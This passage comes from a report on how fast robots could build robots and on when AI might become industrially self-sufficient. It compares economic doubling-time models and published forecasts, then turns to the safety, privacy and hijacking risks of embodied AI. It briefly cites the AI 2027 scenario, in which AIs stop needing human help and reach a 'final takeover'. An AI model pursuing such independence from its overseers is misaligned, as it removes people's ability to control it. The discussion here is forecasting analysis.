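These figures are for American manufacturing in 2022. The note gives them in billions, but they must be in trillions, because manufacturing is about a tenth of an economy that produced some $26 trillion that year. Davidson and Hadshar then adjust their estimate. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the calculation leaves out the cost of human labour. But automated factories could run day and night, and very capable AI managers might make them two to four times as productive. These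 adjustments bring the estimate to a year or less.

The second method asks how long a humanoid takes to earn its own price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock, and is twice as productive as the average worker, does six times as much:

payback time = $100,000 / $240,000 per year ≈ 5 months

This is too short because it assumes that robot makers already have their factories. A factory's cost is normally spread over perhaps ten years of output. If the number of robots is to double in T years, new factories have to pay for themselves in T years instead, which multiplies their share of each robot's cost by 10/T. Suppose that $20,000 of the $100,000 price pays for the factory. In thousands of dollars, the robot breaks even when

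240 × T = 80 + 20 × (10 / T), which gives T ≈ 1.1 years

If factory costs made up the whole price, T would be about two years. Davidson and Hadshar also estimate one to two years. They then halve that estimate because they assume that half the cost of making a robot today goes to human mental work that AI would do almost for free.

Both estimates therefore come to about one year only after adjustments of roughly a factor of two that nobody has measured, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude at one point that the first doublings would take "a few years", which is probably the safer estimate. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was strong.

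*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses similar numbers to estimate a payback time of under six months. It treats this figure as cautious because outside investors could pay for new robots faster than the existing robots earn money. That only holds while robots are a small part of the economy, because once they make up most of it, there is little outside money left to invest.

### Shulman's earlier version

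Shulman had made a similar argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2023, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. In his version, AI first directs human workers to convert the car industry to making robots. Each robot costs $50,000 and does work worth a few hundred thousand dollars a year, so it pays for itself in months. Shulman acknowledges that doubling everything in a year would raise the cost of factories about tenfold, but he expects mass production, better designs and the removal of human mental labour to cut costs by roughly the same factor. He concludes that the first doublings would take less than a year and later ones a few months.

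The estimates differ mainly because Davidson and Hadshar hold physical technology fixed for the first doubling, while Shulman includes improvements that come from making robots by the billion. On Todd's learning curve, costs fall about tenfold when production grows a thousandfold. Shulman's figure is therefore plausible for an industry that has already scaled up with human help, but too fast for one that is just starting.

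Shulman applies the same reasoning to energy in the 80,000 Hours interview. The best solar panels in sunny deserts already generate the energy used to make them in about two-thirds of a year. Building the panel factories quickly would lengthen that time. But the price of panels has fallen from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to around $1, and he thinks another tenfold improvement could cut the doubling time for energy to a month. Price is an imperfect guide to the energy needed to make panels, since much of the fall came from cheaper labour and larger factories, which don't necessarily save energy.

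### Measuring the whole economy

Manufacturing can't copy itself without other industries, because it buys ore, electricity and buildings from them. Some of what it makes, such as bread and medicines, is no use for building factories. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) accounts for both facts by using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from every other.

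A one-product economy shows how the calculation works. Suppose that $1 of yearly output uses up $0.50 of materials and energy, requires $0.65 of equipment and buildings, and wears out $0.05 of them. If the economy reinvests everything left over, its growth rate is

g = (1 − 0.50 − 0.05) / 0.65 ≈ 0.69 per year

and its doubling time is 0.69 / g, or one year. Binder does the same with the full tables, looking for the mix of industries that can grow fastest together.

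Binder's technical post *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1* gives a doubling time, after allowing for construction delays and harder mining, of 1.2 years if factories run at the pace of a national emergency and nine months if they never stop. If people consume some of the output, the doubling times lengthen to about 2.2 and 1.2 years.

The speed at which self-building robots could multiply depends less on the robots themselves than on buildings, machinery and power supply, which are slower to expand. A $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock pays for itself in six weeks, and making robots and computing ten times as expensive doesn't change the estimated growth rate much. Forethought's second estimate is therefore wrong to start from the robot, although its correction for factories makes up for much of the error.

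The one-year figure also applies only to an economy that already makes mostly machinery, metal and power plants, whereas the American economy now makes mostly consumer goods and services. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the shift from one to the other and finds that energy production would take about four years to double the first time and about two years the second. These estimates are more useful for the first few years.

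Binder's estimate is the most careful of these, but it does not independently confirm the others, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with suggesting their first method, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments.

### Why learning can't speed growth forever

If technology stayed the same, the number of robots would keep doubling at a steady pace. But manufacturers get better at making robots as they produce more. Davidson and Hadshar assume that when robots become twice as easy to make, their number grows twice as fast. Based on other industries, they guess that it would take one to five doublings for robots to become twice as easy to make. The figure for the economy as a whole is three. That also matches Todd's learning curve, in which each doubling cuts costs by 20%, since three such cuts reduce costs by almost half.

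Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. The total time is

3 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 3 × 2 = 6 years

However many doublings there are, they all fit into six years. The table starts with a million robots.

| Time since the start | Doublings so far | Robots | Next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 million | 1 year |
| 3 years | 3 | 8 million | 6 months |
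| 4.5 years | 6 | 64 million | 3 months |
| 5.25 years | 9 | 512 million | 6.5 weeks |
| 5.99 years | 27 | 134 trillion | 17 hours |

Just after the last row, the formula gives an infinite number of robots, so some physical constraint must stop the growth before then. The formula would reach that point after two years if the doubling time halved with every doubling, and after ten years if it halved every five doublings.

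Davidson and Hadshar think energy would set the limit. Like Shulman, they calculate from sunlight, and 5% of it could run about 100 trillion humanoids, just short of the table's last row. But this leaves out the power used by the smelters and factories that make the robots. People already use around 10 trillion watts, and 5% of sunlight is about a thousand times that, or ten doublings. If all of industry's energy use doubled along with the robots, it would reach the limit after about 5.4 years, when a doubling still took more than six weeks, so doubling times would never fall to hours. Shulman adds that beyond roughly this point, waste heat would start to make the planet uninhabitable, so further growth would have to move into space.

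### What fruit flies and rats can tell us

Davidson and Hadshar also look to biology for an upper bound on speed. In ideal conditions, a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in a week and lays up to 100 eggs a day. A pair could become 202 adults in eight days, doubling about every 29 hours. Rats, which are stronger and cleverer, can double in about six weeks. So they suggest that the number of robots could, at the fastest, double in days or weeks.

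The analogy shows that no law of physics prevents a body with a brain from copying itself that quickly. It is little evidence of whether machines that also have to make steel, chips and power lines could do it. Fruit flies eat sugar and yeast made by other organisms, much as von Neumann's machine picked ready-made parts out of its sea. Cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, can double in a day or less, but they can't build anything larger than themselves. But as Shulman says, a new chip can run a trained AI immediately, whereas nobody can copy one into a brain that grows its own random connections.

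Biological growth rates are also not a true upper bound. Evolution would not necessarily have produced the fastest possible rate, just as it never produced a bird that flies as fast as a jet. The comparison is most useful for showing that fast self-copying is possible in principle.

### Mines, power plants and permits

A new mine can take well over a decade from discovery to production, and a large power plant takes years. An economy that depends on them could still double faster than that, because builders can start more projects at once. If mines take three years and the economy doubles every year, firms have to start building enough mining capacity for eight times current demand. That is possible, but they would have to invest based on a forecast.

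Delays matter much more as growth speeds up. In the simple model of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, each dollar of capital produces p dollars of new capital a year, which starts work after a delay of L years. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = p × e^(−gL)

The last factor is there because machines now coming into use were ordered when the economy was smaller. With a six-month delay, the doubling times are as follows.

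| Output per dollar of capital (p) | No delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| $1 a year | 8 months | 12 months |
| $10 a year | 25 days | 3 months |
| $100 a year | 2.5 days | 6 weeks |

Making capital 100 times as productive speeds growth only about eightfold if construction still takes six months. The main weakness of the six-year example is that it assumes cheaper robots always mean faster growth. Learning would also have to shorten building times, which are limited by steps such as waiting for concrete to set. Construction delays therefore have little effect on the estimate of one year but seriously weaken any forecast of days.

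Getting permits can take longer than building. Shulman expects some places to waive them, for the same reason that they would welcome robots. Dubai and many Chinese cities show how fast construction can then go. But a small place that waived permits would still need to import ore, chips and machine tools, and larger countries could refuse to sell them.

### Scarce materials and slow inputs

Copper is a good test of whether materials would run short. Doubling the world's equipment would take roughly 800 million tonnes, about as much as has ever been mined, because nearly all of that copper is still in use. *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1* estimates that this would lower the copper content of ore from new mines from 0.5% today to about 0.37%. In an economy ten times as large, it would be around 0.15%, and mining each tonne of copper would take more than three times as much equipment. At about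 0.1%, most of the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and the energy needed to extract it jumps at least a hundredfold.

Before that, makers could switch from copper to aluminium, which is far more abundant. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one but weighs half as much. Mining is only about 1% of output, so its costs can rise a lot without slowing the economy much. Oil is a bigger problem, because most of it would be used up by the time the economy had grown to four times its size. Binder finds that replacing fossil fuels with solar power, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would make the doubling time closer to two years than one.

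A harder objection is that one slow input can hold back everything else. If people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before workers run out. Binder replies that AI will probably have learned the remaining tasks by then. Lee's point about scattered tasks also applies here.

Chips could be the input that slows growth. One commenter on *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1* thinks they might limit the fourth doubling even if they don't limit the first, because the industry is complex and its equipment takes a long time to make. Binder answers that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, but admits that the tables could hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry.

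Shulman's figures suggest that money wouldn't be the obstacle. TSMC had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned about $100 billion of plant and equipment. To pay for duplicating that plant and equipment out of one year's sales, it would have to charge about 2.4 times as much. A $30,000 AI chip would then cost about $73,000. A chip that did the work of a $100-an-hour professional would earn that in a month. But an input that makes up a small share of costs can still be slow to supply. Gears are also a small part of the economy, yet they limit how many humanoids anyone could build today. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and paying it double wouldn't immediately double its output.

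### Who would want so much?

Another commenter asks who would buy a new car every other day. There would be demand for at least the first few doublings, since Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. Growth could also continue while people consumed part of the output. If the economy reinvested half its output, both total output and the goods going to people would still double every 20 months.

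After that, demand would have to come from something other than ordinary consumer spending. Governments might want weapons, companies more computing, and some people projects in space. An arms race has no natural limit, but it isn't inevitable, and a rich society at peace might well choose to slow down. According to an introduction to Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Weak demand is a good reason to doubt that growth would continue to the heat limit, but not to doubt that it would start.

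### Why many economists expect much less

The historical record supports the sceptics. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a debate about explosive growth, points out that American growth has stayed at around 2% a year for more than a century, even though electricity, modern chemistry and computers each transformed the material world. At that rate, output doubles every 35 years. *The Limits to Explosive Growth*, from the American think tank FAI, expects AI to speed growth up, but by orders of magnitude less than the explosive forecasts.

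The theoretical disagreement comes down to one assumption. In the simplest growth model that allows an explosion, output is proportional to capital:

Y = A × K, so growth = s × A − d

Here, s is the share of output that people reinvest, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. Growth never slows in this model, because each new machine is as useful as the first. In the real economy, extra machines are less useful, because a second lathe is worth little if there is nobody to run it. Electricity and computers made workers more productive without adding to their number. Robots that could do every job would in effect add workers, so the past growth rate of 2% is weak evidence of how fast an economy with such robots would grow. If some essential input still couldn't be multiplied, extra machines would again become less useful.

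In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found that many lacked numbers. Critics might say, for instance, that physical limits would soon slow growth, without calculating how much growth those limits would allow. Erdil and Besiroglu thought regulation could prevent explosive growth, but probably only if countries coordinated worldwide and kept it up.

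Some of the dispute is about what to measure. Binder forecasts physical output, such as tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours, and doesn't convert it into GDP. If machines made goods almost free, people might spend most of their money on land, live music and human company. GDP could then grow far more slowly than the number of robots, and an economist who predicted modest GDP growth might be right even if the number of factories grew tenfold. Military power and control of the physical world would depend on the factories rather than on GDP.

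### Is one year too slow?

Other critics think these estimates are too cautious because they are based on factories designed for people. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* leaves out offices and other things that only human workers need. It also assumes cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since in a fast-growing economy a machine built to last 30 years would spend most of that time as a negligible share of all machinery. With labour almost free, older methods can also make sense, such as those of a 1947 steel mill, which needs many more workers but much less machinery. Binder's central estimate becomes four to eight months, without any new technology beyond the AI and robots.

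An engineer commenting on that post suggests starting with miniature machines, which would later build full-size ones. Many industrial processes run about five times as fast at a fifth of the size, so the engineer estimated that a miniature, self-copying machine shop could double in about five weeks. But ovens and electric motors don't speed up in the same way, and nobody has built such a shop.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder considers how fast energy production alone could double with better technology. In today's economy, a solar power system takes about 1.6 years to produce the energy needed to build another. Binder designs a much lighter system, with thin plastic panels that robots roll out across the ground and replace after a year, and estimates that the system and the factories that make it could double in ten days to a month. Some of the parts are unproven, and researchers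 have tested one of the battery catalysts for only hundreds of hours.

This is a better guide to the maximum speed than fruit flies are, because it includes the materials and energy an industrial system would need. But it covers only power. Binder expects mining and smelting to keep up fairly well and is much less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, which have longer supply chains and are harder to calculate from basic physics.

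## When robots might build robots: the forecasts compared

Robots that build robots could multiply quickly once machines do all the work, but forecasts of when that will happen differ by half a century. This is partly real disagreement, but largely because the forecasts are about different events. For example, they may predict when AI will be able to do research, when a robot will be able to assemble a computer, or when the economy could keep running if every human died.

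*AI 2027* is an April 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It runs from better coding assistants to superintelligence (AI much better than the best person at every mental task) and then to a robot economy. In July 2026 the group followed it with *AI 2040*, which describes what governments should do instead. Kokotajlo responded to Todd's estimate of a billion robots a year with what he called wild guesses about how fast production could grow. If people treated humanoids as the key to winning a world war, production might go from 10,000 a year to a billion a year in five years. He thought the same increase would take about a year with superintelligence directing everything.

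Ryan Greenblatt gives his dates and reports Cotra's in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). Other forecasts come from Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of anyone who wants to take part. It has a series of ten robotics questions made with Epoch AI, and separate ones such as *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*.

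In the table, "parity" has Cotra's meaning: losing the AIs would hurt an industry more than losing the people.

| Kind | Event | Who and when | Forecast | Conditional on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable AI | Superintelligence | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | December 2027 | a scenario, not a median |
| Capable AI | Superintelligence | AI Futures Project, July 2026 | 2030 | no government slowdown |
| Capable AI | Parity in AI research | Cotra, spring 2026 | median early 2030 | nothing stated |
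| Capable AI | Parity in AI research | Redwood Research, spring 2026 | median early 2031 | no aggressive policy to slow AI |
| Robot skill | A robot that learns tasks from video costs under $20,000 | Metaculus, July 2026 | 74% before 2030 | nothing |
| Robot skill | Robots build a personal computer unaided | Metaculus, June 2026 | August 2030 | nothing |
| Robot skill | Robots build a small house unaided | Metaculus, December 2026 | August 2032 | nothing |
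| Robot skill | A reliable, general household robot | Metaculus, October 2025 | August 2032 | nothing |
| Robot skill | A robot on sale can safely change a nappy | Metaculus, October 2025 | July 2041 | nothing |
| Scale | Someone launches a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing | Metaculus, December 2026 | 80% before 2031 | nothing |
| Scale | A billion humanoids a year | Kokotajlo, 2025 | about a year after superintelligence | AI runs the effort and governments waive red tape |
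| No people needed | A robot economy that can run alone | *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 2030 | superintelligence in December 2027 |
| No people needed | Parity across the AI supply chain | Cotra, spring 2026 | median mid-2032 | nothing stated |
| No people needed | Parity across the AI supply chain and in war | Redwood Research, spring 2026 | median late 2034 | no aggressive policy to slow AI |
| No people needed | Self-sufficient AI | Cotra, January 2026 | more likely than not by early 2036 | nothing stated |
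| No people needed | Self-sufficient AI | Lee, 2026 | under 10% within 20 years, median 50 years, 10–20% never | nothing stated |

Cotra's dates don't quite fit together. Her median for parity across the AI supply chain is mid-2032, but in the debate with Lee she gives self-sufficiency a 50% chance within ten years. Parity looks harder to reach than self-sufficiency, because an industry that stops without people can hardly have achieved it, so self-sufficiency should come no later. The ten-year figure may be a round number, in which case her real median for self-sufficiency is sooner.

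### What the Metaculus dates are about

A robot that builds a personal computer would presumably assemble standard parts made in other factories. That would be progress in assembly, but it wouldn't change mining or chipmaking. Building a small house involves heavier and less predictable work, and forecasters expect robots to do it two years later. Both estimates come from fewer than 20 people, so neither deserves much weight.

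Small differences in the wording of a forecasting question can move the predicted date by years. Forecasters expected a reliable household robot nine years before one that could change a nappy. A nappy-changing robot must be safe with a baby, and a company must be willing to sell it, so harder movements can't explain the whole gap. A factory robot that handles gears doesn't have to meet either requirement, so forecasts for home robots may be a poor guide to dates for industrial ones.

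The 80% probability given to a $500 billion project is the most striking figure in the series, since IDC expects only about 750,000 humanoids a year by 2030. At $20,000 each, they would sell for $15 billion a year. Investors would commit 33 times that much only if they expected demand to jump, or if the project covered many other kinds of robot. But the forecast is only that someone will launch such a project, and companies and governments often announce large sums long before they spend them.

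### Capable AI, and the lag after it

A forecast of self-sufficient AI is really two forecasts:

date of self-sufficient AI = date when AI could do all the work + lag until enough machines are doing it

Most of the rows on capable AI concern only the first term. Denain and Rivière estimate only part of the second, because they assume that capable robots already exist. Cotra and Lee forecast the sum, so two people could give the same date while disagreeing about both terms.

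Greenblatt's medians for AI research and for the whole supply chain are more than three and a half years apart, and Cotra's are about two and a half years apart. Redwood Research warns that such gaps overstate the lag when both steps could take very long. For example, suppose capable AI takes 2, 4 or 20 years and the lag after it is independently 1, 2 or 10 years, with each value equally likely. The median for capable AI is 4 years and the median lag is 2. The nine possible totals are 3, 4, 5, 6, 12, 14, 21, 22 and 30, so the median total is 12 years. Subtracting 4 from 12 gives an apparent lag of 8 years, four times the true median.

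Greenblatt's median dates for parity in AI research and for AI that beats top experts at everything they do remotely are about 3.5 years apart. But if parity comes before 2035, he expects the second milestone to follow only about 1.75 years later.

### The robot economy in AI 2027

In the scenario where companies keep racing, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and the robots follow in 2028 and 2029. AI first directs people to build robot factories, and those robots then build more factories, power plants and chip plants. The United States and China each set aside special zones where the robot economy can operate without restrictions, because neither wants to fall behind. By 2030 the AIs no longer need human help.

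The authors are much less confident in their date for robots than in their date for AI. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that robot doubling times are hard to predict. Asked why two years pass between superintelligence and the AIs' final takeover, he replies, "I don't think we thought that much about the exact timing." So 2030 is plausible as a detail in a story, but it shouldn't count as an independent estimate of how long industry would take.

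By the time *AI 2027* was published, even its AI dates were earlier than its authors' median forecasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland write there that those medians ranged from 2028 to 2035, and that the scenario shows something closer to the single most likely year. Kokotajlo's own median was 2027 when the project began but had moved to 2028 by publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

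By December 2025 the group had adopted a better model and pushed back its median for full coding automation by three to five years. Then, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again and estimated that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario.

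At 75% of the scenario's pace, the 32 months from April 2025 to superintelligence would take

32 / 0.75 ≈ 43 months,

which ends in late 2028. Adding the scenario's two years for robots gives late 2030, or 2031 if the robots run late too. But the 75% comes from measures such as how much AI speeds up programming, which tell us little about robot factories. The August model also leaves out the automation of hardware research and any unusual speed-up in making chips. Its forecasts assume that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government slowdown would make them too early without showing that the model was wrong.

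### What divides Cotra and Lee

Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about how long adoption would take once AI has the mental abilities for self-sufficiency. They are closer on when AI will have those abilities than their overall dates suggest. Cotra recalls a tweet in which Lee said he wouldn't be surprised if that happened within ten years. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because that industry likes new technology, faces little consumer regulation, and could buy or replace suppliers that automate too slowly. She also expects earlier AI systems to be running much of the supply chain by then, so companies could deploy the last generation quickly.

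This is a reasonable account of AI companies and chip designers. It fits power stations and mines less well, because they need permits and inspections, and their equipment lasts for decades.

Lee expects 10 to 20 years to pass between a working prototype with all the relevant human abilities and 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable robots. Going from 10,000 robots to 100 million takes about 13 doublings, which means one every nine months over ten years or one every 18 months over 20 years. Both rates are faster than that of drone production, which has recently taken 33 months to double. Lee's median is 50 years because he thinks nobody is close to such a prototype and people may remain essential for the last few percent of tasks. Subtracting the 10 to 20 years of scaling up leaves 30 to 40 years for those two problems.

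Cotra's forecast also requires far fewer robots. She thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies. If humanoid sales grew from 50,000 in 2026 to IDC's 750,000 in 2030 and kept growing at that rate, makers would have sold about 3 million by the end of 2031. This would not take a wartime effort, though the robots sold in earlier years would have to still be working. Her ten-year forecast therefore depends much more on whether robots can do the work than on how many of them factories can make.

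**Would smarter AI shorten the lag?** Every past lag from prototype to mass use occurred when humans did the engineering. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects AI research to produce systems that learn physical skills from orders of magnitude less data. The remaining work would then mostly be making enough machines and putting AI in charge of them. Lee thinks much smarter AI would take longer than Cotra expects to discover radically new technology.

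Suppose the lag today is 15 years, with ten spent on design and debugging and five on building factories, testing and waiting for permits. If AI made design and debugging ten times as fast, the total would fall to six years. Even faster design could not bring it below five years unless the other steps sped up too. Some of those steps are hard to speed up. For example, a full 5,000-hour test of a finger joint takes seven months of continuous running, although a company can test thousands of joints at once or run them under extra stress.

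Kokotajlo's forecast of one year from superintelligence to production of a billion robots a year leaves almost no time for such steps. Output would have to double every 26 days if it started from the late-2026 rate of about 64,000 a year, or every 55 days if the world were already making 10 million humanoids a year. He envisions converting existing car plants, so the robots wouldn't have to build all of that capacity themselves, but someone would still have to supply billions of precision gears.

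**Could AI skip ordinary robots?** Cotra thinks AI might first become self-sufficient by another route. Superintelligent systems in a data centre could direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee uses biology to argue the opposite. Aeroplanes outdo birds in many ways, but nobody can build a machine that lands on a branch and flies on as little energy as a bird. Robot hands that heal and work for decades may likewise need a technology that takes decades to develop, though he doesn't claim that it is impossible.

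This route has no production trend to extrapolate. Anyone who thinks it very likely should expect self-sufficiency soon after superintelligence, even if humanoid robots are still clumsy, and slow progress in robot factories would hardly change that expectation.

### Robot and driverless-car dates have often slipped

In April 2022 Elon Musk hoped to start producing Tesla's Optimus robot in 2023. In July 2024 he said Tesla would have useful robots working in its own plants in 2025 and, he hoped, high-volume production for other companies in 2026. In January 2025 he expected to build several thousand that year, but Tesla shipped a few hundred at most. His latest date for large-scale production is the fourth quarter of 2027.

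In July 2024 high production was expected in about 24 months, and in December 2026 it was expected in about 11. The expected wait shortened by 13 months while 29 months passed. At that rate, the remaining 11 months would take about 25, and large-scale production would start around the end of 2028. Two statements are weak evidence for a trend, but the delay is much smaller than "always a year away" would suggest.

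Sceptics have also been wrong about Optimus. On the Metaculus question *Will Tesla mass produce humanoid robots*, forecasters put the chance that Tesla would make 1,000 identical humanoids by the end of 2027 at 33% in October 2024, but only 8% by September 2025. Within a year of that low, Tesla was making several hundred a week, enough to pass 1,000 in about a month. The question requires robots that perform tasks autonomously, however, and machines running programmed routines may not qualify.

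In January 2018, Rodney Brooks published dozens of dated predictions about robots, driverless cars and space travel, and he has reviewed them publicly every New Year since. Many of his dates take the form "no earlier than". He predicted that dexterous hands would be generally available no earlier than 2030, and that a laboratory would demonstrate a robot able to get around almost any American home no earlier than 2026. Figure AI's September 2026 trial in 30 unfamiliar homes is consistent with the second prediction, although it covered only three chores.

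Brooks was right to be cautious about driverless cars when several carmakers were promising them for around 2020. But a "no earlier than" date is wrong only if the event happens before it. If dexterous hands don't arrive until 2060, his 2030 date will still count as correct. The scorecard is good evidence against people who promised robots early, but we can't use it to estimate how late robots will be.

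Waymo shows how long rollout can take after a machine works. In 2015 a blind man rode alone through Austin in one of its cars, on public roads. In 2018 the company said its planned fleet of up to 20,000 Jaguars, due by about 2022, could provide a million trips a day. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, less than a tenth of the rate it had projected.

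Waymo nonetheless grew quickly for a while, from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, a 25-fold rise. Weekly rides then took about 19 months to roughly double. Cotra can cite the fast period as evidence that physical technology spreads quickly once the software is good enough, while Lee can cite the eight years before it and the slowdown after it as evidence against that view.

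In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a slower scenario from November 2025, household robots reach Waymo's 2025 level of reliability and adoption between 2028 and 2030. They would have real customers in a few places, but most homes would still not have one.

### AI software has beaten most forecasts

In October 2026, Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The least accurate were the general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding prediction records. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

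Over longer periods the record is more mixed. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI for 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Around 2000 the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each expected it in the late 2020s. Their forecasts look far better now than they did for most of the years since. Cotra's 2020 report had a median of 2050. She has since moved her forecasts much earlier, so any bias in her AI forecasts has been towards caution.

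### Which record applies

The recent record in software is the better guide to the date of capable AI, and it suggests that forecasts around 2030 could be too late. Driverless cars and Optimus are better guides to the lag that follows, and in both cases the people building the machines expected them too soon. Lee's doubts about hands and repair also concern this lag, as does Cotra's estimate of a "couple of years", which would be remarkably short for any complex machine.

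Driverless cars are an imperfect precedent. Waymo needs permission city by city and shares the road with children and cyclists, while robots that build robots can work behind a factory fence. A self-sufficient AI population could also have far better engineers than Waymo had in 2015, because many of them would be AIs. But it would need machines for thousands of jobs, some of them at remote mines, while Waymo had to automate only one job, in a car that already worked.

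If AI could do the mental work by about 2030, a lag of five to 15 years would put self-sufficiency between 2035 and 2045. That range is a judgement rather than a calculation, but it doesn't depend on the fastest industrial rollout in history, or on several decades in which very capable AI fails to improve robot hardware. Cotra's date is at the early end of the range, while Lee's is well outside it, mainly because he thinks some tasks will remain hard to automate even after robots become common.

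### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee each name things to watch over the next two to three years. The last column gives a starting point for comparison.

| Observation | Effect | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose robot learning stagnates | Cotra would expect the robot route to take longer | Helix 2.5 succeeded in 56% of trials in unfamiliar homes |
| Machines of any kind take over few new tasks in the AI supply chain | Cotra would expect slower progress overall | she guesses AI still needs tens of millions of people |
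| Humanoid numbers take off, even with poor hands | Lee would expect self-sufficiency relatively soon | more than 38,000 shipped in nine months |
| Cost and ease of repair improve faster than expected | Lee would shorten his timeline | Tesla was still trying to make Optimus last longer than a month |
| Robots improve quickly but firms buy few humanoids | Lee would take it as a sign that people remain essential | fewer than one humanoid in five went to a factory or warehouse |

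Cotra and Lee disagree about what progress in specialised machines would show. If fixed robot arms and driverless trucks took over another tenth of the work in chip plants and mines, Cotra would think her forecast was on track, while Lee would see the pattern he expects, in which people still do the last few percent. He wants to see humanoids that an employer can put to work in a growing share of jobs. Cotra's proposed count of the people AI can't do without would test both views, since Lee expects the number to stop falling while it is still large.

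Robots' speed is a less useful signal. Epoch AI found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but a robot can work 20 hours a day. In that time, it would do nearly seven hours of human work at a third of human speed, which is close to a full shift, or two hours at a tenth of human speed.

The surge in humanoid shipments already looks a little like the take-off that Lee said would prove him wrong. But so many of the robots dance, greet visitors or collect data that the surge doesn't yet show that employers can use them in place of workers. A better test would be repeat orders from factories that have run humanoids for a year and paid for their repairs.

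## How a body changes accidents, hacking and misuse

A robot's mistake can injure someone directly, while a chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it. Perlo and colleagues note, however, that researchers have studied robot safety for decades, and most of the problems have a precedent in cars, factory machines or security cameras.

### Old dangers and new ones

In 1979 a parts-carrying robot killed Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, and a jury later ordered the manufacturer to pay his family $10 million. Factories have mostly used fences to keep robots and people apart. A robot that helps in a kitchen or a nursing home can't work behind a fence, because it has to be within reach of people, including some who can't get out of its way.

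Physical harm is also hard to undo. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't restore a lost finger. Cars and power saws carry the same risk, and their makers test a design thoroughly before selling it. Software companies often release a product early and fix it when users complain. A robot's maker can change the robot's software every week, so it may be tempted to release early too.

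People have little time to step in, either. The distance a machine covers before a supervisor stops it is

distance = speed × reaction time

If a supervisor takes two seconds to notice a problem and press a button, a car at 100 km/h travels another 56 metres. A robot arm moving at one metre a second travels two metres, which is further than many arms can reach. Factories have long avoided this delay with automatic stops, such as a press that halts when a hand breaks a light beam. This works because nobody should ever be inside the press, but a robot that lifts people out of bed has to touch them, so it can't simply stop whenever it detects a person.

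Phones and smart speakers have already brought cameras and microphones into private places. A robot can carry them from room to room, and it needs its cameras on to avoid obstacles such as pets.

Machines with the same design can share the same fault. Defective Takata airbags, for example, led to the recall of tens of millions of vehicles. Worn or ageing parts fail at different times in different cars, but a bad software update can affect every robot in a fleet on the same day. A software fix can spread just as fast, which is an advantage over retraining thousands of people.

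### Four kinds of risk

Perlo and colleagues sort the risks of embodied AI into physical, informational, economic and social ones. Physical risks include accidents and deliberate harm. In one accident, a Unitree G1 humanoid kicked a small child in the stomach at a public show in China, according to *Robot kopol malé dieťa do brucha, incident vyvolal veľké obavy* (Herda, 2026). Deliberate harm includes attacks with armed drones, which armies already buy in large numbers, and attacks by people who take over someone else's robot.

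Informational risks are privacy violations and misinformation. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported that in 2024 strangers took control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American homes and shouted racist abuse through the speakers. One owner's app showed that somebody was using the live camera. A robot's operator can also choose to share recordings. 404 Media reported in 2023 that Serve Robotics had given Los Angeles police video from a delivery robot as evidence against people who had tried to steal the robot. Such a robot also films everyone else it passes on the pavement.

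A talking robot can make false statements just as a chatbot can, though having a body does little to worsen that problem. Errors about the robot's surroundings are more serious. If its model misidentifies drain cleaner as washing-up liquid, the robot may wash dishes with it.

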